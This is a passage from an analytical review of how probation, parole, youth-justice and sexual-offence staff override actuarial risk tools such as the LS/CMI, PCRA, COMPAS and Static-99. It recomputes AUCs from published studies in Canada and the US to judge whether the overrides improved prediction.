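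The last column of the table is there because one figure is easy to misread. Frechette and Lussier cite a study of 38,689 people in Ontario, apparently the thesis Orton's article is based on, that found an AUC of 0.740 for the LSI-OR's scored part and 0.456 for the override. The second figure is the AUC of the override decision alone, treated as a separate risk test. It does not mean that overrides reduced the tool's AUC from 0.740 to below chance, because it is not the AUC of the adjusted level, which still contains most of what the score contributed.

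An AUC below 0.5 for the override decision means that people with an override tended to reoffend less than people without one. This is expected when officers mostly raise people with low scores, who seldom reoffend. In the third row of the table, the people officers raise reoffend at a rate of 22 percent, more than twice the usual rate at the low level, and the adjusted levels are more accurate than the original ones. The decision alone still has an AUC of 0.468, because 22 percent is below the caseload's overall rate of 31 percent. In the second row, the decision has almost the same AUC, but the adjusted levels are slightly less accurate than the original ones. The AUC of 0.456 therefore doesn't show whether Ontario's overrides helped, but the comparison of original and adjusted levels shows that they made the levels less accurate.

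One early Ontario study found that overrides improved prediction. Frechette and Lussier describe it in little detail, and it appears to be L. Girard's 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, written when the LSI-OR was new. It included only 19 overrides, 2.7 percent of a sample of about 700. If people like those 19 reoffend at a rate of 40 percent, chance alone would produce between 4 and 11 reoffenders among them about 94 percent of the time. That range is wide enough to make the same set of upward overrides look either mistaken or justified. The officers may have been saving overrides for real exceptions, as Meehl advised, but 19 cases are too few to tell whether the result reflects that or luck.

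### Quebec's smaller share of overrides

Quebec began using the LS/CMI when a new corrections law took effect in 2007. According to *Do the Redundant and Locally Dependent Items of the LS/CMI Contribute*, the law requires an assessment of every convicted person at the start of the sentence, and a probation officer or prison counsellor carries it out. Frechette and Lussier wrote in 2021 that Quebec had used a tool with an override "until recently". *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) examines the LS/CMI and a second instrument used in the province, the ORAC-PCQ.

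Quebec's officers overrode scores much less often than Ontario's. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 people, and Cohen and colleagues report that 237 of them, or 6.5 percent, had an override. In Frechette and Lussier's sample of 15,744, the rate was 4.1 percent. Their yearly rate stayed between 3.6 and 4.8 percent and was highest in 2008, the first year of their data. The LS/CMI's developers reportedly recommended overriding about 5 percent of cases. Quebec's rates were close to that, and Ontario's was about three times as high. Ontario's officers overrode the scores of 15.1 percent of people convicted of non-sexual offences, so sexual offences don't explain the gap between the provinces.

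Guay and Parent found that, among people whose risk level was overridden, the AUC was lower for the adjusted levels than for the original ones. Analyzing these people separately keeps cases without overrides from masking the change. The results don't support the idea that officers who override less often make better overrides because they wait for clearer exceptions.

This is weaker evidence against overrides than it appears, because the AUC among people with an override can fall even when overrides make the forecasts more accurate. This can happen when some people are moved down and others up to the same level. In the invented caseload, suppose officers lower 100 people from high to moderate, of whom 40 reoffend, and raise 100 from low to moderate, of whom 25 reoffend. Both moves improve the forecasts, since 40 percent is nearer to the moderate rate of 30 than to the high rate of 60, and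 25 percent is nearer to 30 than to the low rate of 10. The AUC for the whole caseload rises from 0.759 to 0.773, but among the 200 people with an override it falls from 0.59 to 0.50. The original levels correctly ranked the first hundred above the second, while the overrides put all 200 at moderate.

Guay and Parent's sample had a mixture of this kind, with 144 people moved to a lower risk level and 93 to a higher one. Some of the fall they found could therefore have come from good overrides that happened to converge. They also report that upward and downward overrides had different results, which is another reason not to judge the two together. Ontario's evidence doesn't have this problem, because it covers whole caseloads, but it includes so few downward overrides that it gives an agency little guidance on whether officers should be free to make them.

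### Why the direction differs within Quebec

In Guay and Parent's sample, 61 percent of overrides lowered the person's risk level. Frechette and Lussier studied the same tool in the same province, and 76.5 percent of the overrides in their sample raised it. This difference is easier to interpret when overrides are expressed as a share of everyone assessed.

| | Guay and Parent | Frechette and Lussier |
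|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 3,646 | 15,744 |
| Raised | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Lowered | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Officers raised people's risk levels at similar rates in the two samples, but lowered them about four times as often in Guay and Parent's sample. This accounts for almost all of the difference in override rates.

Frechette and Lussier suggest that the LS/CMI's user guide may encourage upward overrides. The guide lets officers lower a person by only one level but sets no limit on raising them, which could give the impression that the tool underestimates risk more often than it overestimates it. Officers kept to the one-level limit for 152 of the 153 people they lowered. They raised 497 people, 62 of them by two levels. The guide might help explain why upward overrides dominated in this sample, but it can't easily explain why they didn't in the other sample, where officers were using the same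 tool.

A difference in scores could also contribute, since a caseload with more high scorers has more people who can be lowered, although the larger sample already had many high scorers. Its average score was 20.3, just inside the high level. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 16 percent of people started at very high and could not be raised, while 4 or 5 percent started at very low and could not be lowered. Officers who chose people and directions at random would therefore have lowered slightly more people than they raised. By that standard, Guay and Parent's downward majority is fairly ordinary, and the larger sample's strong upward majority needs explaining.

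Differences in scores can't explain the fourfold gap. In the larger sample, overrides were more common among people who scored from 11 to 22 than among those who scored higher, but officers still changed only 3.6 percent of levels in that range, up or down. If everyone in Guay and Parent's sample had scored in that range, and officers had made overrides at the same rate and always downward, they would have lowered 3.6 percent of levels, which is less than the 3.9 percent Guay and Parent found.

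The timing of the assessments is a more promising explanation. Frechette and Lussier deliberately used only assessments from the start of the sentence. A violent or sexual conviction is already on file by then, so a cautious officer has a reason to raise someone's risk level. Many reasons to lower it, such as finishing treatment or keeping a job, take months to appear. Guay and Parent's sample consisted of people on probation and people released from custody. If officers assessed some of them later in their sentences, they would have had more reasons to lower the risk level. This is a conjecture, and differences between local offices could have had a similar effect.

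Frechette and Lussier had no data on reoffending, so the larger sample can't show whether officers were right to raise people's risk levels. It also can't show whether those officers lowered too few people's levels or the officers in Guay and Parent's sample lowered too many.

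## Adult case records from the United States

The US federal courts run their own probation service. Its files record the original risk level, the adjusted level and any later arrests for hundreds of thousands of people, a combination that Frechette and Lussier lacked in Quebec. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) used 58,524 first PCRA assessments from August 2012 to December 2013. The 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues covers 259,571 people whom officers first scored between August 2012 and July 2017.

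The two studies cover overlapping periods, so most people in the smaller study are probably in the larger one too, and the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. Each team included someone who had helped build the PCRA and so had a stake in its scores. However, the published tables are detailed enough to redo most of the calculations, and the smaller study has some breakdowns that the larger one lacks.

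In the smaller study, 85 percent of the people were on supervised release, which follows a federal prison term, and the rest were on probation. Some were well into their supervision when the courts introduced the PCRA, so their officers may have known them for months before scoring them. If familiarity helps officers spot exceptions, these officers had a better chance of doing so than those in Quebec, who overrode scores at the start of the sentence.

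### Ninety-nine overrides in a hundred go up

Federal officers overrode 9.4 percent of risk levels in the smaller study and 10.6 percent in the larger one. Of the 27,480 overrides in the larger study, 12,321 came under the policy on sexual offences and 1,931 under the other policy categories. The remaining 13,228, or 48 percent, were discretionary.

In their smaller study, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten put the discretionary share of overrides at about 31 percent, but they counted differently. Officers had labeled 57 percent of the overrides discretionary. The researchers used text-mining software to sort the officers' written reasons, and moved 45 percent of those discretionary overrides into a policy category. The difference between the two studies' published shares therefore doesn't show that officers came to rely more on discretion.

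Less than 1 percent of the overrides in the larger study (about 254 of 27,480) lowered the person's level. If officers had chosen people and directions at random, about 38 percent would have done so. The contrast is sharpest at the ends of the scale. Officers raised 12,766 of the roughly 82,000 people whom the PCRA rated low, or nearly one in six, and lowered 33 of the roughly 22,000 whom it rated high, or about one in 670. If these overrides corrected the tool's mistakes, the PCRA's low ratings would have to be wrong about a hundred times as often as its high ratings.

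Discretionary overrides were usually modest. About three-quarters of those applied to people who started at low moved them up one level, to low/moderate. Under the sexual-offence policy, officers moved 90 percent of people who started at low straight to high. Together, the overrides doubled the share of people at the high level in the smaller study, from 5.7 to 11.4 percent, and raised it from 8.5 to about 15 percent in the larger one.

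### Accuracy among people with an override

Cohen and colleagues calculated AUCs for arrests within two years, first with the original levels and then with the adjusted ones.

| Kind of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sexual-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

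These figures cover only the people whose risk level an officer changed, about one in nine of those under supervision. Officers left the rest at the level the PCRA assigned, so the AUC of 0.56 after overrides does not apply to the federal levels as a whole.

The other policy categories, such as persistent violence and severe mental illness, show the smallest fall in the table, though chance is unlikely to explain it. Some overrides in these categories come closest to improving a prediction. Of the 787 people whom officers moved out of the moderate level on these grounds, nearly all to high, police arrested 33.6 percent within two years. That rate is very close to the midpoint, about 34 percent, at which a move from moderate to high stops making the forecast worse.

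### Working out the discretionary AUC

Readers can recompute the discretionary figures from the number of people at each level and the share whom police arrested. At the original low level, 7.4 percent of 6,851 people is 507 people with an arrest, which leaves 6,344 without one. The points then come from pairing each person who had an arrest with each person who didn't, with half a point for a tie.

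| Level | People | Arrest rate | Arrested | Not arrested | Points (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: low | 6,851 | 7.4% | 507 | 6,344 | 1.61 |
| Original: low/moderate | 4,426 | 20.6% | 912 | 3,514 | 7.39 |
| Original: moderate | 1,919 | 29.3% | 562 | 1,357 | 5.92 |
| Original: high | 32 | 18.8% | 6 | 26 | 0.07 |
| Adjusted: low | 175 | 9.7% | 17 | 158 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted: low/moderate | 5,169 | 7.6% | 393 | 4,776 | 1.00 |
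| Adjusted: moderate | 3,731 | 18.1% | 675 | 3,056 | 4.36 |
| Adjusted: high | 4,153 | 21.7% | 901 | 3,252 | 8.66 |

Take the second row. Each of the 912 people with an arrest ranks above the 6,344 people without one at the low level and ties with 3,514 at their own. That earns 6,344 + 1,757 = 8,101 points each, or 7.39 million in all. The four original levels earn 14.99 million points from 1,987 × 11,241 = 22.34 million pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. The adjusted levels earn 14.03 million from almost the same number of pairs, which gives 0.63. (The arrests add up to 1,986 the second time because the published rates are rounded.)

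Most of the loss comes from overrides that moved people from different levels to the same one. Of the 4,153 people whom officers raised to high, about 1,835 came from moderate, 1,394 from low/moderate and 925 from low. The overrides removed the PCRA's distinctions among these groups, even though police arrested people from the moderate level about four times as often as people from the low level.

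The fall of 0.04 may understate the harm from discretionary overrides, because an AUC calculated only among people with an override can miss most of it. Suppose officers had raised everyone in this group by one level for no good reason. Everyone would have kept their place relative to the others, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.67. Federal officers came close to such a uniform increase, since about three-quarters of their discretionary overrides were moves of one level up. This AUC mainly reflects how uneven the moves were. To find out whether officers were right to raise these people at all, a researcher has to compare them with people whose levels officers left alone.

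### When one level holds almost everyone

Under the sexual-offence policy, 11,502 of the 12,321 people with an override, or 93 percent, ended at the high level. That level included about 95 percent of the people police later arrested and about 93 percent of those they didn't, so it barely separated the two groups. The AUC is calculated by comparing each person who was arrested with each person who wasn't. In roughly 89 percent of these pairs, both people were at the high level. Each of these ties counts as half a point, so together they contribute about 0.44 to the AUC. The other pairs add about 0.07, for a total of 0.51.

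Even if officers had chosen 819 people with no later arrest to place below high, the AUC would have risen only from 0.51 to 0.54. The figure of 0.51 is therefore a result of the rule and is very weak evidence of how well officers judge individuals. The rule also accounts for much of the fall in AUC from 0.67 to 0.56 across all overrides, since it produced 45 percent of them.

The courts intended the top level partly as a temporary placement. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten explain that the policy recommended that officers start people convicted of sexual offences at that level while reviewing each case, then lower those who did not need it. Both federal studies used the level from the first assessment, so they cannot show how many people officers later moved down. The courts have since changed the policy.

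Even as a temporary measure, the rule discarded information that officers could have used to decide whose case to review first. Within this group, police arrested 6.5 percent of the people the PCRA had rated low, 16.2 percent of those rated low/moderate and 25.0 percent of those rated moderate.

### The whole federal caseload

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten published the 12-month arrest rate for nearly every combination of original and adjusted level, and for people without an override. They also counted the officer's monthly contacts with each person and with people who knew them, such as employers and relatives.

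| Original level, and what officers did | People | Any arrest | Violent arrest | Contacts a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, left there | 17,881 | 4.0% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| Low, raised to high | 1,272 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 3.1 |
| Low/moderate, left there | 21,593 | 10.9% | 2.2% | 1.7 |
| Low/moderate, raised to high | 1,157 | 10.8% | 2.7% | 3.3 |
| Moderate, left there | 10,197 | 21.0% | 5.3% | 2.5 |
| Moderate, raised to high | 907 | 21.0% | 5.3% | 3.7 |
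| High, left there | 3,350 | 32.0% | 8.7% | 3.3 |

Police arrested people whom officers had raised to high risk at about the same rate as people who stayed in the category that the first group had been raised from. The pattern was nearly the same for smaller increases. Police arrested 3.6 percent of those raised from low to low/moderate and 12.6 percent of those raised from low/moderate to moderate.

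The published study doesn't include an AUC for the whole caseload, but these rates are enough to calculate one. It is about 0.70 for the original levels and 0.67 for the adjusted ones. Overrides for fewer than one person in ten caused that loss of 0.03. The loss is also the better figure to set beside Ontario's results, because it compares people with an override to everyone else.

Arrests for violence, which include homicide, kidnapping, rape and other sexual assault, robbery and assault, can be used to test the defence that officers are watching for grave offences. By the same calculation, the AUC for these arrests falls from about 0.72 to 0.70. It should have risen if officers were good at spotting people who might commit such offences. Officers moved 1,272 people from low to high, and police arrested about 8 of them for violence within a year. If they had been arrested at the same rate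 as people whom the PCRA itself rated high, the number would have been about 111.

A year is a short time to observe rare offences, and the measure would miss a sexual offence that involved no assault. Still, violent arrests among the more than 3,300 people whose risk level staff raised show no sign of a danger that the PCRA scores did not reflect. A possible exception is the group that started at low/moderate, whose rate was slightly higher, a difference of about six people.

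Closer supervision may again have prevented some arrests, because officers did act on the new levels. People they raised from low to high got almost as many contacts as people who had scored high. Among people overridden from low, 55 percent received treatment under a probation office contract, compared with 10 percent of people whom officers left at low.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because people with an override had the same overall arrest rate, 15.0 percent, under their original and adjusted risk levels. The argument fails because both rates count the same arrests among the same people. They would match even if supervision had prevented half of the arrests that would otherwise have happened.

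The smaller study gives a better reason to doubt that the officers were right. If they were, the extra supervision must have offset the extra danger almost exactly in each of three groups, those who started at the low, low/moderate and moderate levels. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that there was little extra danger to offset. The matched comparison in the larger study addresses the question more directly.

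Officers' rare downward overrides look better. In the smaller study, officers lowered 62 people from low/moderate to low and 20 from moderate to low/moderate. Police arrested six of these 82 people within a year, compared with about eleven expected from the usual rates at their original levels. If those rates applied to this group, six or fewer people would be arrested by chance about one time in fifteen.

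In the larger study, officers lowered 175 people to the low level, most of them from low/moderate, and police arrested 9.7 percent of the group within two years. That is below the midpoint between the two levels' arrest rates, about 12 percent, so on average these moves made the forecasts more accurate. With so few people, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 5 to 14 percent. Some of the 82 people in the smaller study are probably also in this group. The result fits Meehl's argument, which supports downward overrides better than upward ones. Officers might not do as well if they lowered ten times as many people, because the additional cases would probably be less clear.

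### Nebraska and the discretion inside the score

State agencies publish far less about overrides than the federal courts do. Researchers often test whether a state's tool predicts reoffending, but many don't examine overrides. Jimenez, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and Application of the LS/CMI in Nebraska Probation*, examined the records of 19,344 people over five and a half years and found a correlation of 0.21 between the total score and a return to probation or jail. They don't report data on overrides, so their study can't show whether overrides by Nebraska's officers made the predictions more or less accurate.

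Jimenez and colleagues cite a review by Olver, Stockdale and Wormith of 128 studies, in which Level of Service tools had an average correlation with reoffending of 0.43 in Canada and 0.22 in the United States. An officer in Nebraska is therefore overriding a weaker prediction than an officer in Ontario, and has more room to improve on it. The Ontario finding that overrides reduce accuracy might not hold where the score is less accurate. The federal results suggest that it holds in the United States, but they concern a different tool.

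Nebraska's main contribution is an experiment on scoring. *Validation Study of the LS/CMI Assessment Tool in Nebraska* (Wiener, Reed and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report on the state's probation records, had mentioned anecdotal signs that officers used the tool somewhat subjectively. It recommended training and an experiment to check for racial bias. The state then had 213 officers score the same nine-page interview with a 24-year-old man who had a drug offence and a long record. Half of the officers read about a Black man named Tyrone Ferguson and half about a white man named Tanner Fitzgerald. Some scored him before a day of training on the scoring rules, and the others afterwards.

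The man's race made no detectable difference to his score. Training affected scores on six of the eight groups of items. The average score for education and employment fell from about 5.3 to 3.3, while the score for family and marital problems rose from about 0.6 to 1.8. These changes largely cancelled out, so the average total stayed close to 24, in the high risk level.

Individual officers disagreed much more than the steady average suggests. Before training, the totals had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a third of officers would have been more than 4 points from the average, and about a quarter would have placed this man outside the high level. Training didn't bring officers closer together, as the standard deviation among those who scored him afterward was about 8 points.

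All of these officers had the same facts, and none used an override. We can't tell from one written case how often officers disagree about real people, whom they can question further. But if a different officer would put roughly a quarter of the people scored near the middle of a level into another level, differences in scoring could move more people than overrides do, without leaving a written reason. A researcher who compares original and adjusted levels attributes all of that disagreement to the tool.

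### COMPAS in Wisconsin and other states

Very little has been published on how often probation and parole staff override COMPAS, and even less on whether they are right to do so. The most complete counts come from the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Community Corrections Program* (2023), an evaluation for the state legislature that covers people who began supervision from January 2019 to December 2021.

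Wisconsin's probation and parole agents raised the supervision level after 25,107 assessments, or 36.7 percent, and lowered it after 608, or 0.9 percent. The total override rate is more than three times the federal one. Overrides were almost as skewed toward raising the level as in the federal system, with 41 upward for every downward one. The Legislative Audit Bureau doesn't state how many assessments the percentages are based on. The percentages imply about 68,400, but the bureau's count of COMPAS risk levels covers 87,327. With the larger number as the base, agents would still have raised the level after 29 percent of assessments.

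The two sets of levels give a rough check on those figures.

| Level | Share by COMPAS | Share as agents assigned it | Usual time between meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.6% | 18.6% | 90 days |
| Medium | 40.2% | 39.0% | 30 days |
| High | 19.2% | 42.3% | 14 days |

The number of assessments at the high level rose from 16,758 under COMPAS to 36,771 under the levels agents assigned, so agents must have moved at least 20,000 people up to high. The medium level stayed about the same size because roughly as many people entered it as left it. If everyone met an agent at the usual interval for their level, the COMPAS levels would require about 11.5 meetings per person a year and the assigned levels about 16.5, an increase of more than 40 percent. Agents can change how often someone has to come in, so the real increase may differ.

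These counts don't measure whether the agents were right. Some overrides followed a second, more specialised assessment, which Wisconsin uses for offences such as sexual crimes and drunk driving. Agents who replaced the COMPAS level because of that assessment are counted together with those who relied on their own judgement, so 36.7 percent can't be read as the rate at which agents trusted their own judgement over the score.

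The differences between regions are harder to defend. Agents raised 20.6 percent of levels in the region around Wautoma and 42.2 percent in the region around Kenosha. The agents all work for one department and use the same tool, so a twofold gap makes it likely that similar people get different levels in different places. Caseloads do differ, and a region with more people convicted of sexual offences would have more overrides. Unless the regional differences reflect real differences in risk, they add error of the kind that Dawes, Faust and Meehl attributed to inconsistent judgement.

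An upward override in Wisconsin can also remain in place after the reason for it has passed, because many reviews are late. Agents are supposed to review each person's level every 6 or 12 months, depending on the level, but they missed the deadline for 65.9 percent of the 193,718 reviews due in those three years. Nearly a third of all reviews were more than 30 days late. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections told the auditors that workload might explain the delays, and upward overrides add to that workload. In *DOC Response and Status Updates to LAB Recommendations*, the department's managers promised quarterly reports on overrides to higher levels, broken down by agent, unit and region. These reports could show whether a region's high override rate comes from a few agents or from most of them.

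Other published work on COMPAS mostly concerns the scores themselves or an earlier stage of a case. Probation staff in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS to choose supervision levels, but Blomberg and colleagues tested only the scores the county used before trial. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) is a manual for the reports staff write before sentencing.

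Lansing's New York figures are based on the supervision level that COMPAS recommended, not the level the officer finally chose, but they suggest where an override could improve forecasts. Among people recommended for medium supervision with a prompt to consider high, 47.0 percent were rearrested. That is above 44.8 percent, the midpoint between the rates for ordinary medium and high recommendations, so raising everyone in the prompted group to high would have made the forecasts slightly more accurate. The prompt came from a fixed combination of two scores, so New York could get that gain by changing the cut-off, without asking officers to judge each case.

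## Case records from youth justice, sexual-offence tools and prisons

In adult probation and parole, staff mostly use overrides to raise risk levels, and the new levels usually predict reoffending less well than the original ones. The pattern could differ elsewhere. Young people change quickly, so a youth worker has more reason to doubt a score based partly on their past. Staff who deal with sexual offences often have tools designed for those cases, and prison staff can observe the people they assess on a daily basis.

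### Youth override rates from 7 to 74 percent

Most of the youth studies examine the YLS/CMI, which has 42 items and four risk levels. *Predictive validity of the youth level of service/case management inventory* (Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir, 2016) compared 204 young people who had committed sexual offences with 185 who had committed other offences. According to Cohen and colleagues, staff raised the risk level of 74 percent of those with a sexual offence and 41.6 percent of the others, and never lowered anyone's.

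Other youth studies found far fewer overrides. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) found a rate of 10.8 percent among 1,259 young people. In Ohio, which has its own youth tool, McCafferty's *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* found a rate of 7 percent. In Parent and colleagues' Quebec sample, youth workers overrode the risk level for 200 of 597 young people, or about a third.

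Part of this range comes from how researchers chose their samples. Frechette and Lussier's highest figure for young people, 58.7 percent, appears to be the rate for the two groups in the 2016 article combined. More than half of those young people had committed a sexual offence, because the researchers wanted two groups of similar size to compare. In the Quebec sample, fewer than 10 percent had. If sexual offences made up 10 percent of a caseload and staff overrode scores at the 2016 rates, the overall override rate would be about 45 percent. That is still more than six times the rate in Ohio, so most of the gap between Ohio's rate and 58.7 percent must have another cause.

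Local habit is the most likely explanation for differences in override rates. Rates varied between Ohio's counties, although they all use the same tool. At the Quebec youth centre, the risk level determined how often workers met a young person, and a senior manager told the researchers that workers used overrides to change how often they met. Sentences there averaged about six months, and Parent and colleagues suggest that some workers raised the level to get more time with a young person whose problems were hard to treat. A high override rate in such a place mostly reflects how well the meeting schedule suits the caseload, rather than how often the tool misjudges risk.

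Overrides may also depend on the decision that follows the assessment. Chappell and colleagues studied detention screening, in which staff decide whether to hold a young person in custody before the case is settled. Of the youth studies that Parent's team reviewed, theirs was the only one in which upward overrides did not outnumber downward ones. An upward override in detention screening can put a young person in custody that night, while on probation it usually leads to more appointments. Staff may be less willing to raise a risk level when the consequence is so immediate, though the difference could also come from the agency's rules.

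### Whether the new levels predict better for young people

The number of overrides limits what each youth study can show about accuracy, so the table gives it beside the result.

| Study | Young people with an override | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues (2016), sexual offences | about 151 of 204 | weaker |
| Schmidt and colleagues (2016), other offences | about 77 of 185 | weaker |
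| Parent and colleagues | 200 of 597 | slightly stronger, not statistically significant |
| Schmidt and colleagues (2024) | about 136 of 1,259 | no better than chance among those with an override |
| McCafferty | about 770 of 11,008 (weighted) | slightly weaker, not statistically significant |

The 2016 article reports the clearest negative result, in which overrides weakened the prediction of violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending in both groups. The result for sexual reoffending is the least certain, as it was in Ontario. If 5 percent of the 204 young people committed a new sexual offence, the AUC would be based on about ten reoffenders and have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.18.

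A second negative result comes from a large county juvenile court in the American Midwest. Papp, Campbell and Miller (2020), in *Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System*, examined 3,235 young people and found that Ohio's tool predicted general reoffending significantly better for those with sexual offences than for the rest. Staff nevertheless often overrode the tool for young people with sexual offences. After the overrides, the risk levels were no longer statistically significant predictors of new court petitions or findings of guilt.

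In some of those overrides, staff replaced the level with the result of a specialised sexual-offence assessment rather than with their own judgement. A tool designed to predict sexual reoffending may well do worse at predicting court petitions of every kind. The county's result is therefore stronger evidence against the court's overall practice than against its staff's judgement.

*The Use of the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* covered more than 1,100 assessments in Scotland and found that the tool predicted reoffending well for both sexes, but that overrides often made it less accurate. The tool did poorly with people outside its intended age range of 12 to 17, so a worker who had scored a 19-year-old would have had more reason than most to doubt the result.

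Across Ohio, the original levels predicted reoffending better than the adjusted levels, but chance could explain the difference. This doesn't show that the overrides were harmless, because even random overrides can have little effect on the AUC. Raising 70 people at random from low to moderate in the earlier invented caseload of 1,000 lowers it by only 0.01.

The Ohio sample may also be smaller than it looks, because it is weighted and one young person can count as several. According to Kennesaw State University's *Dr. McCafferty publishes an article in the Journal of Offender Rehabilitation* (2016), a companion article used 2,841 young people in 33 counties. If both articles draw on roughly the same records, the statewide result depends on about 200 actual overrides. The companion article also found that the tool's accuracy differed significantly between counties, so overrides may help in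 some counties and do harm in others without either effect showing in the statewide average.

In Quebec, the change in accuracy was also not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction. Among young people with an override, the AUC rose by 0.005 to 0.046, depending on the kind of reoffending and the length of follow-up. With 200 people, about half of whom reoffend, a single AUC has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the sample is too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

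Even a real gain of this kind would not show that the workers raised the right number of people. At least 122 of the 200 started at the moderate level, and workers moved 103 of them up to high and 19 down to low. If the 19 were less likely to reoffend than the 103, separating them would raise the AUC, even if most of the 103 should have stayed at moderate. In the federal data, overrides had the opposite effect, lowering the AUC by putting people with different risks at the same level.

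The tool also predicted poorly in Quebec, so workers' overrides could not have reduced its accuracy much. Among young people without an override, its AUC was below 0.58 for every outcome, much lower than elsewhere. Parent and colleagues suspect that the centre's in-house training was partly to blame.

Workers there usually completed the assessment between the finding of guilt and sentencing, so the adjusted level could influence whether the judge chose custody or probation. They raised the risk level of 181 young people. The lack of any clear gain in prediction is harder to accept when an override can affect someone's liberty.

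The 2024 result looks much worse than it is. The YLS/CMI predicted general reoffending well in the full sample, but its accuracy fell to chance among young people with an override. Staff were more likely to override scores at the upper end of the moderate level. If every override had moved someone from moderate to high, the whole group would have shared one risk level before the change and another after it, so the AUC would have been exactly 0.5 both times, no matter who reoffended. The real group was more varied, but selecting people with similar scores pushes the AUC towards 0.5 regardless of how good staff judgement is.

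Overrides of people who score near the top of the moderate range may be among the more reasonable ones. These people are probably more likely to reoffend than others rated moderate, so their reoffending rate may be about halfway between the moderate and high rates. In that case, an override would make little difference to the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Tools built for sexual offences

The Static-99 estimates the risk of sexual reoffending from facts about a man's past. Its developers based it on Canadian and British samples in the 1990s, and it became the most widely used tool of its kind. Because it was designed for people convicted of sexual offences, staff who override it can't argue, as they can with a general tool, that it wasn't meant for such cases.

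Karl Hanson, one of those developers, and his colleagues reported a field study of it in 2007. The wider project covered 997 people under supervision in sixteen Canadian jurisdictions and two American states. For 92 people, researchers rated the case again from the file and compared their answers with the officer's. Agreement was acceptable on every item except the decision to override, where it was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Overrides also made the tool slightly less accurate.

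Poor agreement limits how useful overrides can be. By the standard formula for measurement error, an agreement score of 0.15 would make the correlation between override decisions and reoffending about 60 percent lower than if the decisions were perfectly consistent. But the researchers had only a file, while the officers had met the men, so some disagreements may reflect facts that only the officer knew. In those cases, the officer might have been right.

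A longer follow-up, apparently part of the same project, tracked 768 men for an average of seven years (Hanson, Helmus and Harris, 2015, *Assessing the Risk and Needs of Supervised Sexual Offenders*). Overrides of the Static-99 did not improve its accuracy. Seven years was a reasonable time for an improvement to appear if the officers had known something important that the files left out.

In the same study, the 139 officers also completed the STABLE-2007, a structured assessment of psychological risk factors for sexual offending. Its scores improved on the historical tools for sexual, violent and general reoffending, although only among men with complete assessments. Officers evidently had information that could improve a prediction, but they added accuracy only when they recorded it through fixed items, not when they used it to change the Static-99 result directly.

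The developers' advice follows this evidence. In 2010, Anderson and Hanson recommended against adjusting Static-99 results, even for a man with a low score who had committed very violent offences. An evaluator can still describe the violence in a report without changing the score.

Minnesota offers a test of overrides by committees. Before a man convicted of a sexual offence leaves prison there, a panel assigns him one of three risk levels, which determines how widely the authorities notify the community about him. The panel starts from the level suggested by the state's own tool, the MnSOST-3. Its members include the head of the prison or treatment facility, a police representative, a treatment professional, a caseworker and a victim services professional. If several specialists could correct each other's errors, their overrides should do better than a single probation officer's.

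Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a 2018 article by Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque on people released in 2012. Panels overrode about half of the risk levels the tool suggested, and their changes made the predictions significantly less accurate than the tool's alone. The panels could consider facts such as a debilitating illness or a stated intention to reoffend, which come close to Meehl's broken leg, his example of a rare fact that justifies overriding a prediction. But such facts are too rare to account for overrides in about half of all cases.

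Duwe and Rocque call the result unequivocal, but it depends on very few rearrests and reconvictions. Among the 650 people in their full sample, police rearrested 26 for a sexual offence within four years, and courts reconvicted 13. The test of overrides used 441 of the 650, which at the same rates would include about 18 people rearrested and 9 reconvicted.

With 18 rearrests, each person who reoffended accounts for one-eighteenth of the AUC. Ranking one of them above everyone else instead of below would change the AUC by 0.056, more than the whole loss from overrides in the federal caseload. Duwe and Rocque used several measures of accuracy, which guards against the quirks of any one of them, but they all depend on the same 18 rearrests. Duwe works for the Minnesota Department of Corrections and helped develop the MnSOST-3. The study's result is negative, but its size could change considerably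 with a second group of releases.

Researchers usually deal with small numbers by pooling studies, but for many years there were few studies of overrides to pool. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) combined 577 findings from 79 samples. Unstructured judgement was consistently the least accurate method, and statistical tools designed for a particular outcome were the best at predicting it. The review left out adjusted scores, which evaluators commonly used, because researchers had studied them too little. Its averages are therefore indirect evidence about overrides, like those in the older reviews of clinical prediction.

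*Years of Predicting Dangerously* identified five studies that compared adjusted and unadjusted scores for sexual reoffending. Adjustment did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. The author advised evaluators of "sexually violent predators", a legal category in some American jurisdictions, to generally avoid adjusting scores. Five studies that agree are more convincing than Minnesota's alone, but their agreement doesn't show how much adjustment typically reduces accuracy.

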